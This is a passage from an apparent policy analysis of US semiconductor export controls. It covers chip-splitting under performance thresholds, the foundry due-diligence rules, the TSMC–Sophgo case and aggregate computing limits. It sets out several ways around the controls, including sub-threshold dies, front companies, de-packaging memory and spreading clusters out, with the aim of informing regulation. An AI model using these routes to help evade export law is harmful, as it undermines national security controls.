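After the link test was removed, designers reduced arithmetic performance instead. The best-known result is Nvidia's H20, which has a full-sized die and a low TPP. The RTX 4090D, a gaming chip for China, was a simpler case. Nvidia cut the RTX 4090's 16,384 cores to 14,592, which at the same clock speed lowers the TPP from about 5,285 to 4,707. The chip was exempt because it was a gaming product with a TPP below 4,800.

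The L2, a small server card from late 2023, came closest to the ten-part split. Its TPP is 1,544, just under the floor of 1,600, and ten L2s have a combined TPP of 15,440, almost that of an H100. But the L2 has no NVLink, only a PCIe connection that carries about 32 gigabytes per second each way. Each tenth of an H100 in the earlier matrix example needed 306 gigabytes per second. The L2 is useful for running small models, but its slow connection is strong evidence that Nvidia did not design it to be combined into a larger accelerator.

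BIS later restricted Nvidia's H20 without changing the thresholds. According to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), BIS sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter requiring a license for the chip. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that the letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS thus brought back link speed as a criterion, but in a private letter to one company.

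Nvidia's next designs had slower memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly developing new AI chip for China that meets export controls* describes a planned chip, the B30, with GDDR7 memory, the type used in graphics cards, and support for linking several GPUs. A buyer who wants to combine weaker chips needs good links between them. It was unclear from the reports how fast the B30's links would be, and the chip's name changed several times in the leaks.

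### The B30A, half of a B300

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing a single-die version of the two-die B300 for China, with about half the computing power. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025) adds that the specifications were not final.

| | B300 | B30A, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 | 1 |
| Memory stacks | 8 | 4 |
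| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| TPP | 56,000 to 60,000 | 28,000 to 30,000 |
| Price | About $53,000 | About $22,500 |

The TPP range comes from different published ratings of the B300's 4-bit speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA B30A Blackwell chip for China rumored to feature dual die design* relays an analyst's conflicting report that the B30A has two dies. A single-die design fits the halved specifications better and has more support.

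A Blackwell processor is easy to split because Nvidia already makes it from two dies. Adamson and colleagues point out that Nvidia would not have to change its existing designs much and could move production between the B30A and the B300 as demand changed. A company that splits a single-die processor like the H100 cannot shift production this way.

However, the B30A would not have fitted under any written threshold. Half a B300 has the same performance density as the whole chip, about 35, which would have put the B30A in the upper tier. Nvidia seems to have aimed at a political limit instead. On August 12, 2025, President Trump said he might allow the sale of a weakened Blackwell chip and suggested taking "30% to 50% off of it". A limit of this kind encourages splitting, because a buyer who can get half a chip for half the price can buy two for the price of the full chip.

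It is also unclear whether Nvidia originally planned the B30A for China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* says earlier rumors described a similar chip, the B300A, for the general market. If those rumors were right, the B30A was a smaller product that happened to suit the negotiations.

Adamson and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated what a buyer would lose. To match a cluster of B300s, the buyer needs twice as many B30As, which doubles the cost of the network. Servers cost 1.1 times as much in total and energy 0.8 times as much. Weighted by each item's share of a cluster's cost, that gives:

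0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

The energy figure is doubtful because it comes from comparing the H20 with the H200, and half of a B300 should use about half the power of a whole one. Correcting it raises the total only to 1.26. The estimate also assumes that a B30A cluster achieves the same share of its peak speed as a B300 cluster. This is plausible because halving each chip raises data traffic by a factor of only about 1.4, and Nvidia might have given each B30A the B300's full link speed. A penalty of about a quarter is small for a buyer with state support.

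Supporters of selling the B30A argued that it would take customers from Huawei, slow China's efforts to make its own accelerators, and preserve Nvidia's share of a large market. Adamson and colleagues answered that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing would keep some of the market for Chinese suppliers whatever the United States sold. They also warned that B30As would use up dies and memory that American customers wanted.

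They estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than 4 times as much with moderate B30A sales. The first figure overstates the ban's effect because it leaves out smuggling. If China smuggled 4 percent of American production, as they estimated from 2024 data, the ratio would be between 11 and 12 to 1 without any legal sales. Approving the chip would still have cut that lead by about two thirds.

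According to press reports in November 2025, the White House told federal agencies that it would not allow the sale. A month later, the government agreed to sales of the older H200 instead.

### The January 2026 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the H200 decision into a rule on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to send such chips to China with a presumption of denial. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed at which it exchanges data with its working memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

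BIS set these limits to suit existing chips, whereas designers had earlier adapted chips to the limits. Its examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, barely under the new limit of 21,000. It has eight processor dies in one package, each with a TPP of about 2,600, so the limit makes sense for it only if exporters add up all eight. This is further strong evidence that BIS counts TPP for the whole package.

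The policy has no test of performance density, so its two thresholds do not discourage splitting. BIS counts bandwidth to memory wherever the memory is located, unless the exporter has already included it in the chip's link bandwidth. A designer therefore cannot lower the total just by moving memory out of the package. But the policy does not limit link bandwidth, and bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches through its general-purpose links does not count toward the 6,500 limit.

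The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Exports to China and Macau may add up to no more than half of the TPP that customers in the United States have received of the same product.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent remote access by military users and other prohibited parties.
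- The exporter must report the chip's link bandwidth, memory capacity and power use, and explain any change in its specifications since launch.

### Whether half of a B200 would qualify

The B200 is the first version of Nvidia's two-die Blackwell processor. It performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and reads its memory at about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Dividing both figures by two gives a chip that fits:

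| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Half of a B200 | 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Half of a B300 | 28,000 | 4,000 | No |

Half of a B300 exceeds the limit only because of its 4-bit mode. TechInsights' *Blackwell Ultra Emphasizes AI Inference* (2025) puts the B300's dense 4-bit performance about 50 percent above the original Blackwell's. At 8 bits, half of a B300 has a TPP of about 18,000, like half of a B200. Nvidia could therefore bring half of a B300 under the limit by slowing the 4-bit mode by a little over a quarter.

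Half of a B200 would perform much like an H200, with 14 percent more arithmetic throughput and 17 percent less memory bandwidth. One such chip would add little to what China can already apply to buy. The rule's weakness is that BIS presumes it will deny an application for a whole B200 but would consider the same two dies case by case if Nvidia packaged them separately.

The other conditions make such a product difficult, though not impossible. According to BIS's summary, the rule covers chips "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication", which would exclude any new design. The amended regulation does not repeat this requirement. An applicant could argue that only the regulation is binding, but officials have wide discretion in a case-by-case review and could refuse the application on the basis of the summary.

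The cap on exports is a firmer obstacle, because BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory and link bandwidth, memory capacity and power use. Half of a B200 would differ from the B200 on several of these, so US sales of the B200 would very likely not count in setting its cap. Exports are capped at half the number shipped to American customers, so if Nvidia made the chip only for China, it could export none. To export 10,000, it would first have to ship 20,000 to American customers.

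That is conceivable if a cheaper single-die Blackwell sold in the United States, as the rumored B300A was supposed to. Nvidia would still have to show that the exports took no capacity from American orders. This would be hard while American customers were waiting for B200s, since each B200 needs two of the same dies.

### Sales and legislation in December 2026

Few chips shipped under the new policy at first. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

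By then Beijing was the larger obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 deliveries in August. Each company had an American license for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the company gave no reason. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, so most of them cannot have been included in that quarter's sales, and the 600,000 figure may be too high.

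Adamson and colleagues argued against selling the B30A partly on the grounds that China would protect its own suppliers in any case, and Beijing's restrictions support that argument. But they also expected Chinese import restrictions to end soon or shrink, and more than a year later Beijing was still holding back large shipments.

Congress may soon replace part of this policy with a law. In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the final version (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). As of December 5, the final bill had not become law.

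Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the act would ban sales of chips of Blackwell's caliber to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The act's effect on splitting would depend on how the final text defines that caliber. A ban on the whole Blackwell generation would cover half of a B200. So would a performance threshold just above the H200's TPP, but a threshold of 21,000 TPP would not.

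## Limits applied at the foundry and the packaging plant

The limits in entry 3A090 describe a finished chip, but the company that makes the silicon may never handle one. A foundry, which manufactures other companies' chip designs, prints dies on a wafer and may then ship them to a separate packaging company that works for the designer. In that case the foundry knows the size of each die but not how many will share a package. The designer can order dies that are each below the limit and have the packaging company join them into a package above it.

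BIS (2025) described this scheme when it issued its foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025. It said that a contract can forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out even with the file. Since October 2023, BIS had been telling foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090. And an unpackaged die contains no high-bandwidth memory, so a foundry that looked only at its own product would have missed one of the two warning signs.

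### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

The case behind the rule involved dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Alper reported for Reuters that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that these chips were later found in Huawei's AI processors. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

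Patel and colleagues valued the orders at about $500 million, which allows a rough check. That would buy 50,000 wafers at $10,000 each, a plausible price for this process. About 80 Ascend dies of 665 square millimeters fit on each wafer, for a total of 4 million. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about half of the dies, or 2 million, would have no defects. Huawei could also use some of the defective dies by disabling their faulty cores.

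Huawei put one such die in each Ascend 910B and two in each 910C. Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, with a combined TPP of about 12 billion, equal to that of roughly 760,000 H100s.

This was not a clear case of splitting, since half of a 910C has a TPP of about 6,000 and each die was therefore over the limit of 4,800 by itself. Huawei was also on the Entity List. The scheme worked because TSMC did not know what the die was or who would receive it. The case is strong evidence that a foundry can miss a controlled die, but little evidence of how often customers order dies that are each under the limit.

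### Which dies BIS presumes to be controlled

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry can no longer rely on what its customer says about a chip. Whenever a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic circuit, BIS presumes that the circuit belongs in 3A090.a, the upper tier, and that it was designed for data centers. A circuit counts as advanced if it is made on a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or on any process with non-planar transistors. The presumption therefore covers phone and laptop processors as well as accelerators. Companies had to comply from January 31, 2025.

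There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Route | Who must qualify | Transistor limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorized" | No |
| Foundry | The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau, China and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes, and the foundry must attest to the count |
| Packager | A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the work | Yes, and the packager must attest to the count |

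BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Cerebras, and 24 approved packagers, including TSMC. Other companies can apply to a committee of US agencies, which considers their compliance record, their ability to prevent diversion and their home country's export controls. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot qualify, because BIS expects that such a company could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

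An authorized designer is one that BIS has not yet vetted but considers a low risk. Its headquarters must be in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up mostly of US allies, and it must have no parent in an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information, including product names and quantities, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter. The foundry completes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

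BIS meant this status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer could have kept it only by applying for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. In April, BIS postponed the change to December 31, 2026.

The presumption does not apply to goods that exporters classify as computers or boards under 4A090 and a few related entries. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry sends circuits to a designer or a packaging company, where the finished-chip rules had left a gap.

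### Counting the transistors in a package

BIS chose the transistor count because the foundry and the packager can check it between them, whereas TPP depends on the design. They do not count actual transistors. For each die they calculate:

approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

The transistor count for a finished package is the sum of the counts for its dies. Each die's count is the number of transistors the process could fit on it, so a designer cannot lower the total by leaving silicon empty or switching off circuits.

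The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption if the total is below 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, this limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion for those from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028, but the limit presumably stays at 35 billion.

Suppose a designer that is neither approved nor authorized orders a 250-square-millimeter die, on a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimeter. The die has a TPP of 1,500.

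| Arrangement | Transistor count (billions) | Below 30 billion? | TPP of each package | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die in a package | 25 | Yes | 1,500 | Outside |
| Two dies in one package | 50 | No | 3,000 | Upper tier |
| Two packages on one board | 25 each | Yes | 1,500 | Outside |

The two-die package is in the upper tier because its performance density is 6.0. Without the presumption, a foundry that tested each die separately would have found nothing wrong and could have shipped them all. Under the rule, the foundry has to find out how the dies will be packaged. If the foundry or an approved packager packages them in pairs, it can see that the total is 50 billion transistors and cannot give the attestation. If the designer chooses a packager that BIS has not approved, nobody can give the attestation, even for packages with a single die.

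The transistor limit also restricts adding silicon to lower a chip's performance density. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 square millimeters of logic to stay outside 3A090. On the process in the example, that much silicon counts as 50 billion transistors, so an unapproved designer using a modern process has to keep the TPP below 1,600 or apply for a license. On a 16-nanometer process, which fits about 30 million transistors per square millimeter, the same area counts as only 15 billion, so adding silicon still works. Nvidia could sell the full-sized H20 because the designer route has no transistor limit.

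A package with just under 30 billion transistors could still be well over the main TPP limit, although BIS wrote that such a chip is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 56,000 and 208 billion transistors. At the same ratio, 30 billion transistors would give a TPP of about 8,000. An attestation removes only the presumption, so this chip would still need a license if it reached the limits in 3A090, but the foundry would again depend largely on the designer's figures to find this out. A fixed or rising transistor limit also becomes less strict as designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

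### Eighteen months of doubt about enforcement

BIS wrote the foundry rule to rely on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued the same week. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that sending a die to a designer outside China no longer required a license, even if the die was presumed controlled.

The House Select Committee on the CCP said it had become unclear whether TSMC could export unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the foundry rule's checks. The committee suggested that BIS could resolve this with a short clarification or a broader regulation. Guidance dated May 31, 2026 had settled a related question by confirming that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told reporters that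 the guidance did not address front companies that order custom chips from foundries, according to the Miami Herald.

Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS in June to address those orders, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler that the gap "remains open today" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be illegal. But he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, according to the committee's summary of the exchange.

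A ban on supplying front companies applies once the foundry knows or should know that its customer is one, but a license requirement for unvetted designers would have applied before anyone had uncovered the deception. The Sophgo case suggests that uncovering it can take a year or more.

### The narrower routes since November 2026

BIS amended the presumption in its November 2026 rule, so it very likely regards the rest of the foundry rule as in force. BIS says the change leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a license. Morrison Foerster adds that the ways that remain can also depend on where a designer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

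The fullest account comes from a Korean trade newspaper. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the foundry and packager routes no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of two sets of places:

- The country groups that BIS calls D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia.
- The five countries, Singapore among them, that the same rule singled out for their risk of diversion.

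These companies have only the designer route left. According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips, with their transistors split into portions below the limit, from Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

In the earlier example, TSMC could have packaged each of the unapproved Singapore designer's 25-billion-transistor dies singly and shipped them without a license, and the designer could have bought thousands of these packages and connected them on boards. Now TSMC has to treat each package as a 3A090.a chip whatever its size, so an unapproved designer must get BIS's approval or a license even if it splits a custom chip into smaller packages.

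BIS has in effect replaced a limit on performance with a limit on who may order advanced chips. A Chinese-owned designer cannot get onto the approved list, so it would need a license even for a phone processor if a foreign foundry made it with one of these processes.

When BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it also withdrew the worldwide license requirement. A die presumed to fall under 3A090.a therefore probably needs no license when shipped to a designer in an unlisted country, if the designer appears to have no Chinese parent. The amendment is strict on companies in the listed places, but a front company can try to avoid it by registering elsewhere.

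### Objections about cost and delay

The foundry and packager routes were valuable mainly because they were fast. 이 calls the packager route a "fast track" and says its main users were small and medium-sized designers without approved status. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung. They and Korean foundries could lose orders from Southeast Asian customers that now have to wait for a decision from Washington, even when the chip has nothing to do with AI.

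When BIS issued the original rule, it responded to the general complaint about burden. Companies had asked for more detailed guidance on how to check a chip's performance, and a fixed transistor limit provided this. Designers in Taiwan and the two favored country groups account for the vast majority of advanced foundries' revenue, and most could continue without a license. BIS also required foundries to do the reporting because only a few companies can make these chips.

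Its own cost estimate is small. BIS expected 375 more license applications a year, and its standard figure for completing one is 29.4 minutes:

375 × 29.4 minutes ≈ 184 hours

But this estimate covers only the time spent on the application form. A designer could lose far more than half an hour's work if it misses its place in a foundry's production schedule while waiting for a decision. The estimate also predates the November amendment, which probably means many more applications from the five newly listed countries.

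BIS's answer on revenue is also weaker now, because the designers who lose their routes are the ones outside the favored groups. They may be a small part of TSMC's business, but the rule can still determine whether they have a product to sell. BIS could reply that these designers can apply for approval, and that the old routes let a front company through as long as its packages stayed small. It will have to respond to such objections later, since companies can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027.

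### Dies from Chinese factories

These checks can do little to restrict dies that a Chinese foundry makes for a Chinese customer. The US claims authority over many foreign chips made with American equipment, but SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no reason to apply to BIS before it delivers dies to Huawei. The two companies can put as many dies in a package as their engineers can manage.

SMIC may soon not be the only foundry making Huawei's advanced AI chips. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, is reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's contracts for them, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The United States has tried to slow these foundries by restricting the equipment they can buy. These restrictions limit the number and quality of the dies they make, which the presumption cannot do. US officials expected Huawei's capacity for the 910C to rise to "a few million" chips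 in 2026, according to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025).

Packaging in China is less of a gap for dies from foreign foundries. A foundry cannot use its own route to overcome the presumption that a die is a 3A090.a chip if it packages the die there, and no packager on the original approved list has its headquarters in China. The presumption therefore still applies to unpackaged dies sent to a Chinese packaging plant for an unapproved designer. The rule came too late for the dies TSMC had already made for Sophgo. Huawei could package those whenever it had the memory to go with them.

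Packaging can also be undone. Patel and colleagues reported that buyers had obtained high-bandwidth memory by having it packaged beside a cheap logic die, shipping the package to China as an uncontrolled product and removing the memory there. Someone could try the same with small logic packages, taking out the dies and mounting them together. This is a plausible way to salvage scarce dies, but it would be much harder to do in bulk, because a logic die has thousands of tiny connections and the work would damage some of them.

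### False declarations

The transistor count is difficult to fake because the foundry knows its own process and the size of the die, and the packager can see how many dies it mounts. A designer would have to bribe one of these companies or deceive it about facts the company can measure itself.

Ownership is much easier to hide. A shell company can name a director and an address in an acceptable country, and the foundry may have no practical way to find out who pays for the order. For example, until December 31, 2026, a company that passes as a Japanese designer without a Chinese parent can count as authorized and then faces no transistor limit. BIS might notice a new company with unusually large orders in the quarterly reports, but possibly only after the foundry has shipped several months' worth of dies.

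The November amendment makes truthful ownership information more important, because a designer's location and parent now determine whether it can benefit from the transistor count. BIS could have kept the count as an additional test for designers in all countries. That would have caught large multi-die packages from a front company that had passed the ownership check, but it would also have required licenses for many ordinary products from trusted designers.

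### Packages that stay small

The rule adds up the transistors on all the dies in a package, but not across packages. Suppose an unapproved designer in an unlisted country orders parts that are each one tenth of an H100. Each part has roughly 8 billion transistors by actual count and somewhat more by BIS's formula, so an approved packager can truthfully attest that it is far below 30 billion. Ten of these parts are later combined on boards, at a stage that neither the foundry nor the packager can inspect.

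The same is true of approved designers at any transistor count. Nvidia or AMD could sell a line of packages with a TPP of 1,500 each, and the presumption would not prevent it. But these companies depend on BIS's goodwill, and BIS has already used a private letter to stop the H20, which met every written limit. A product openly designed to be rejoined would invite the same response.

In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged the Commerce Department to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". A foundry could help by reporting how many small dies each customer orders, since an order for ten million identical packages is hard to explain as a budget product. The quarterly reports already include quantities, but they cover only authorized designers' circuits that BIS classifies under 3A090.a or presumes to belong there. To limit what a buyer assembles from packages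 that pass every test, regulators would have to count computing power where the buyer installs it.

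## Limits on the total computing power of a site or system

A regulator can limit the total computing power of all the processors that work together, instead of assessing each chip separately. Ten chips that each have a tenth of an H100's computing power then count the same as one H100, provided that the total includes chips that small. US export rules applied this approach to computers long before entry 3A090 existed, and BIS used it again in November 2026 with a limit for data centers.

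| Measure | What exporters add up | Boundary | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance (until 2006) | Operations at any word length, weighted by how the processors are linked | Processors joined by special hardware | Processors on ordinary networks |
| Adjusted Peak Performance (since 2006) | 64-bit operations | Processors that share memory | Shorter operations, processors on ordinary networks |
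| Supercomputer definition (since 2022) | 64-bit or 32-bit operations | 41,600 cubic feet | Shorter operations, hardware outside that volume |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | TPP | One company or country | Chips below the 3A090 limits |
| Data-center rule (since November 2026) | TPP supplied to certain foreign companies | One data center, or several linked ones | Very likely chips below the 3A090 limits |

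### Composite Theoretical Performance

Until 2006, US export rules measured computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The exporter began with each processor's calculating rate and multiplied it by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each operand:

adjustment = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 16-bit operation as half and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. The exporter then added up the processors' scores (TP), starting with the strongest:

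CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is a weight for how well that processor is connected to the others. It was 0.75 for processors that shared memory. For processors that exchanged data over separate channels, it depended on their number and on the speed of the channels:

C = w × min(S ÷ 20, 1)

Here S is the combined speed of the processor's channels in megabytes per second. The factor w was 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that.

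Suppose a designer splits a processor with a score of 4,800 into four parts of 1,200 each. If the parts share memory, the total is 1,200 × (1 + 3 × 0.75) = 3,900. If each part has only a 10-megabyte-per-second channel, the 0.75 weights halve and the total is 2,550. Splitting therefore lowered the score a lot only if the links were slow, which also made the machine less useful. Ten equal parts with good links kept 77.5 percent of the original score. An H100 split across a few boards would probably keep a similar share of its training speed.

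The constants are now outdated. An H100 sends data over NVLink 22,500 times as fast as the 20 megabytes per second that counted at full weight, so the link test would hardly distinguish fast connections from slow ones today. Exporters also did not count processors connected only by a local network or by software. A buyer could therefore order many ordinary computers and build a cluster from them without any single machine reaching the limit.

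### Adjusted Peak Performance and 64-bit arithmetic

The measure that replaced CTP is simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Entry 4A003 covers computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops. APP is calculated by multiplying each processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second, by a weight and adding the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A chip counts as a vector processor only if it has registers that hold at least 64 numbers each. Nvidia's GPUs work on groups of 32, so they probably take the lower weight.

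The exporter adds up the computing power of processors that share memory, meaning each can reach any memory location through hardware alone. GPUs connected by NVLink very likely qualify. Processors connected by an ordinary network don't, as under CTP.

The 64-bit requirement made sense when officials worried mainly about scientific simulations, including those of nuclear weapons, because such simulations usually need 64-bit numbers. AI models use 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and APP excludes operations on them. The table shows the effect on servers with eight accelerators, leaving out their general-purpose processors.

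| Accelerator | TPP of all eight | 64-bit rate per chip (trillions per second) | APP of all eight | Over 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 126,656 | 67 | 161 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 448,000 | About 1.3 | About 3 | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 18,944 | 1 | 2.4 | No |
| Biren BR100 | About 131,000 | None | 0 | No |

The B300 server has 3.5 times the TPP of the H100 server and about a fiftieth of its APP. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuitry from the B300 and increased its 4-bit speed, which suited its AI customers anyway. CTP would have reflected this hardware's speed, because it included operations on short numbers at a reduced weight.

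One strength of APP against splitting is that it counts every processor, however weak. If a designer cuts H100s into tenths, each part still performs 6.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and 35 of them sharing memory exceed the limit. But the designer can keep the parts from adding to the total by removing their 64-bit circuits, which has almost no effect on AI performance.

Paragraph c of entry 4A003 also covers electronic assemblies that are each below the limit but that a company has specially designed or modified to exceed it when combined. This is the closest US rule to a ban on selling an accelerator in pieces. It would cover the module that a customer plugs into a second module if the limit were set in TPP instead of APP.

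Paragraph g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second in one direction. A modern data-center network card carries about 50 gigabytes per second, but the paragraph exempts network access controllers, internal buses and passive equipment, so a buyer can usually build a fast cluster with ordinary network hardware.

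### The supercomputer definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on supercomputers in the rule it released on October 7, 2022. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The volume equals 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet each, and may include the empty floor space between racks.

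An exporter needs a license for many kinds of chips and computers if it knows they are for a supercomputer in China or another arms-embargoed country. These include chips under 3A991, which covers much weaker products than 3A090 does. One paragraph of 3A991 covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, and a tenth of an H100 performs almost 200 trillion at 8 bits. Like 4A003, the supercomputer rule can therefore cover a machine built only from parts with a TPP below 1,600, and the parts do not have to share memory.

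Because the definition counts only 32-bit and 64-bit operations, it treats AI chips very unevenly:

| Chip | Format that reaches the limit first | Rate per chip (trillions per second) | Chips needed | Their aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 64-bit | 67 | 1,493 | 23.6 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 32-bit | 44 | 4,546 | 10.8 million |
| Nvidia L2 | 32-bit | 24.1 | 8,299 | 12.8 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 32-bit | About 75 | About 2,670 | About 149 million |

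A company could operate a B300 system with more than ten times the aggregate TPP of the H20 system before reaching the limit. These figures leave out TF32, an Nvidia mode that accepts 32-bit numbers but shortens them before multiplying. If officials counted TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, 405 H100s would be enough to reach the limit.

A builder can also avoid the volume boundary by spreading the machine out. The reading most favorable to exporters covers a system only if all of it fits inside 41,600 cubic feet, so any larger system is exempt. BIS very probably intends a stricter reading, which covers a system if any part of it that fits inside this volume reaches the limit. Even then, the rule limits only how densely the builder can pack the hardware.

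A server with eight H100s performs 536 trillion 64-bit operations per second. To keep the density below the limit, it needs this much space:

536 ÷ 100,000 × 41,600 ≈ 223 cubic feet

At the rack's height of 6.5 feet, that is 34 square feet of floor. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 43,000 square feet, less than an American football field. A signal in optical fiber would cross a square hall of that size in about 0.3 microseconds, while fast networks across several racks already take 1 to 3 microseconds. The builder would pay for a bigger building and longer optical cables, but the machine would work almost as well. Two smaller halls a short distance apart would have the same effect.

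The volume boundary still covers compact machines as hardware improves. About 35 racks of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 reach the limit at either precision and take up less than a tenth of the 400 rack spaces. To spread out such a system, an operator has to leave most of the hall empty or fill the racks only partly.

### The allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, used legal boundaries instead of volume to limit computing power. It divided the world into close US allies, arms-embargoed countries and a large middle group, and limited the TPP that buyers could receive.

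| Provision | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million | About 1,700 | One recipient in one calendar year |
| Certificate to BIS for shipments to allies | 253 million | About 16,000 | One recipient, cumulatively |
| Country allocation, middle group | 790 million | About 50,000 | One country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Approved company | 5,064 million | About 320,000 | One company in one country, to the end of 2027 |

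Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the allocation for "national validated end users", the companies approved under the last provision, was one generation behind what BIS thought was needed to train the most advanced models.

A country's allocation did not limit its total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that TPP approved under an ordinary license counted against the allocation of the country where the data center stood. Once BIS had approved a company as a validated end user, the company's purchases counted against its own allocation instead. Chips for "universal" validated end users, which could build in many countries under one approval, did not count against the country's allocation. A country could therefore have used up its 50,000 H100s and still received several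 times that number through approved companies.

These boundaries were convenient for BIS, which could add up the TPP from its own license approvals without visiting a data center. But that total could include chips that were never delivered. If BIS approved 10,000 chips and the buyer cancelled the order, the country's allocation would have been too low until BIS corrected it.

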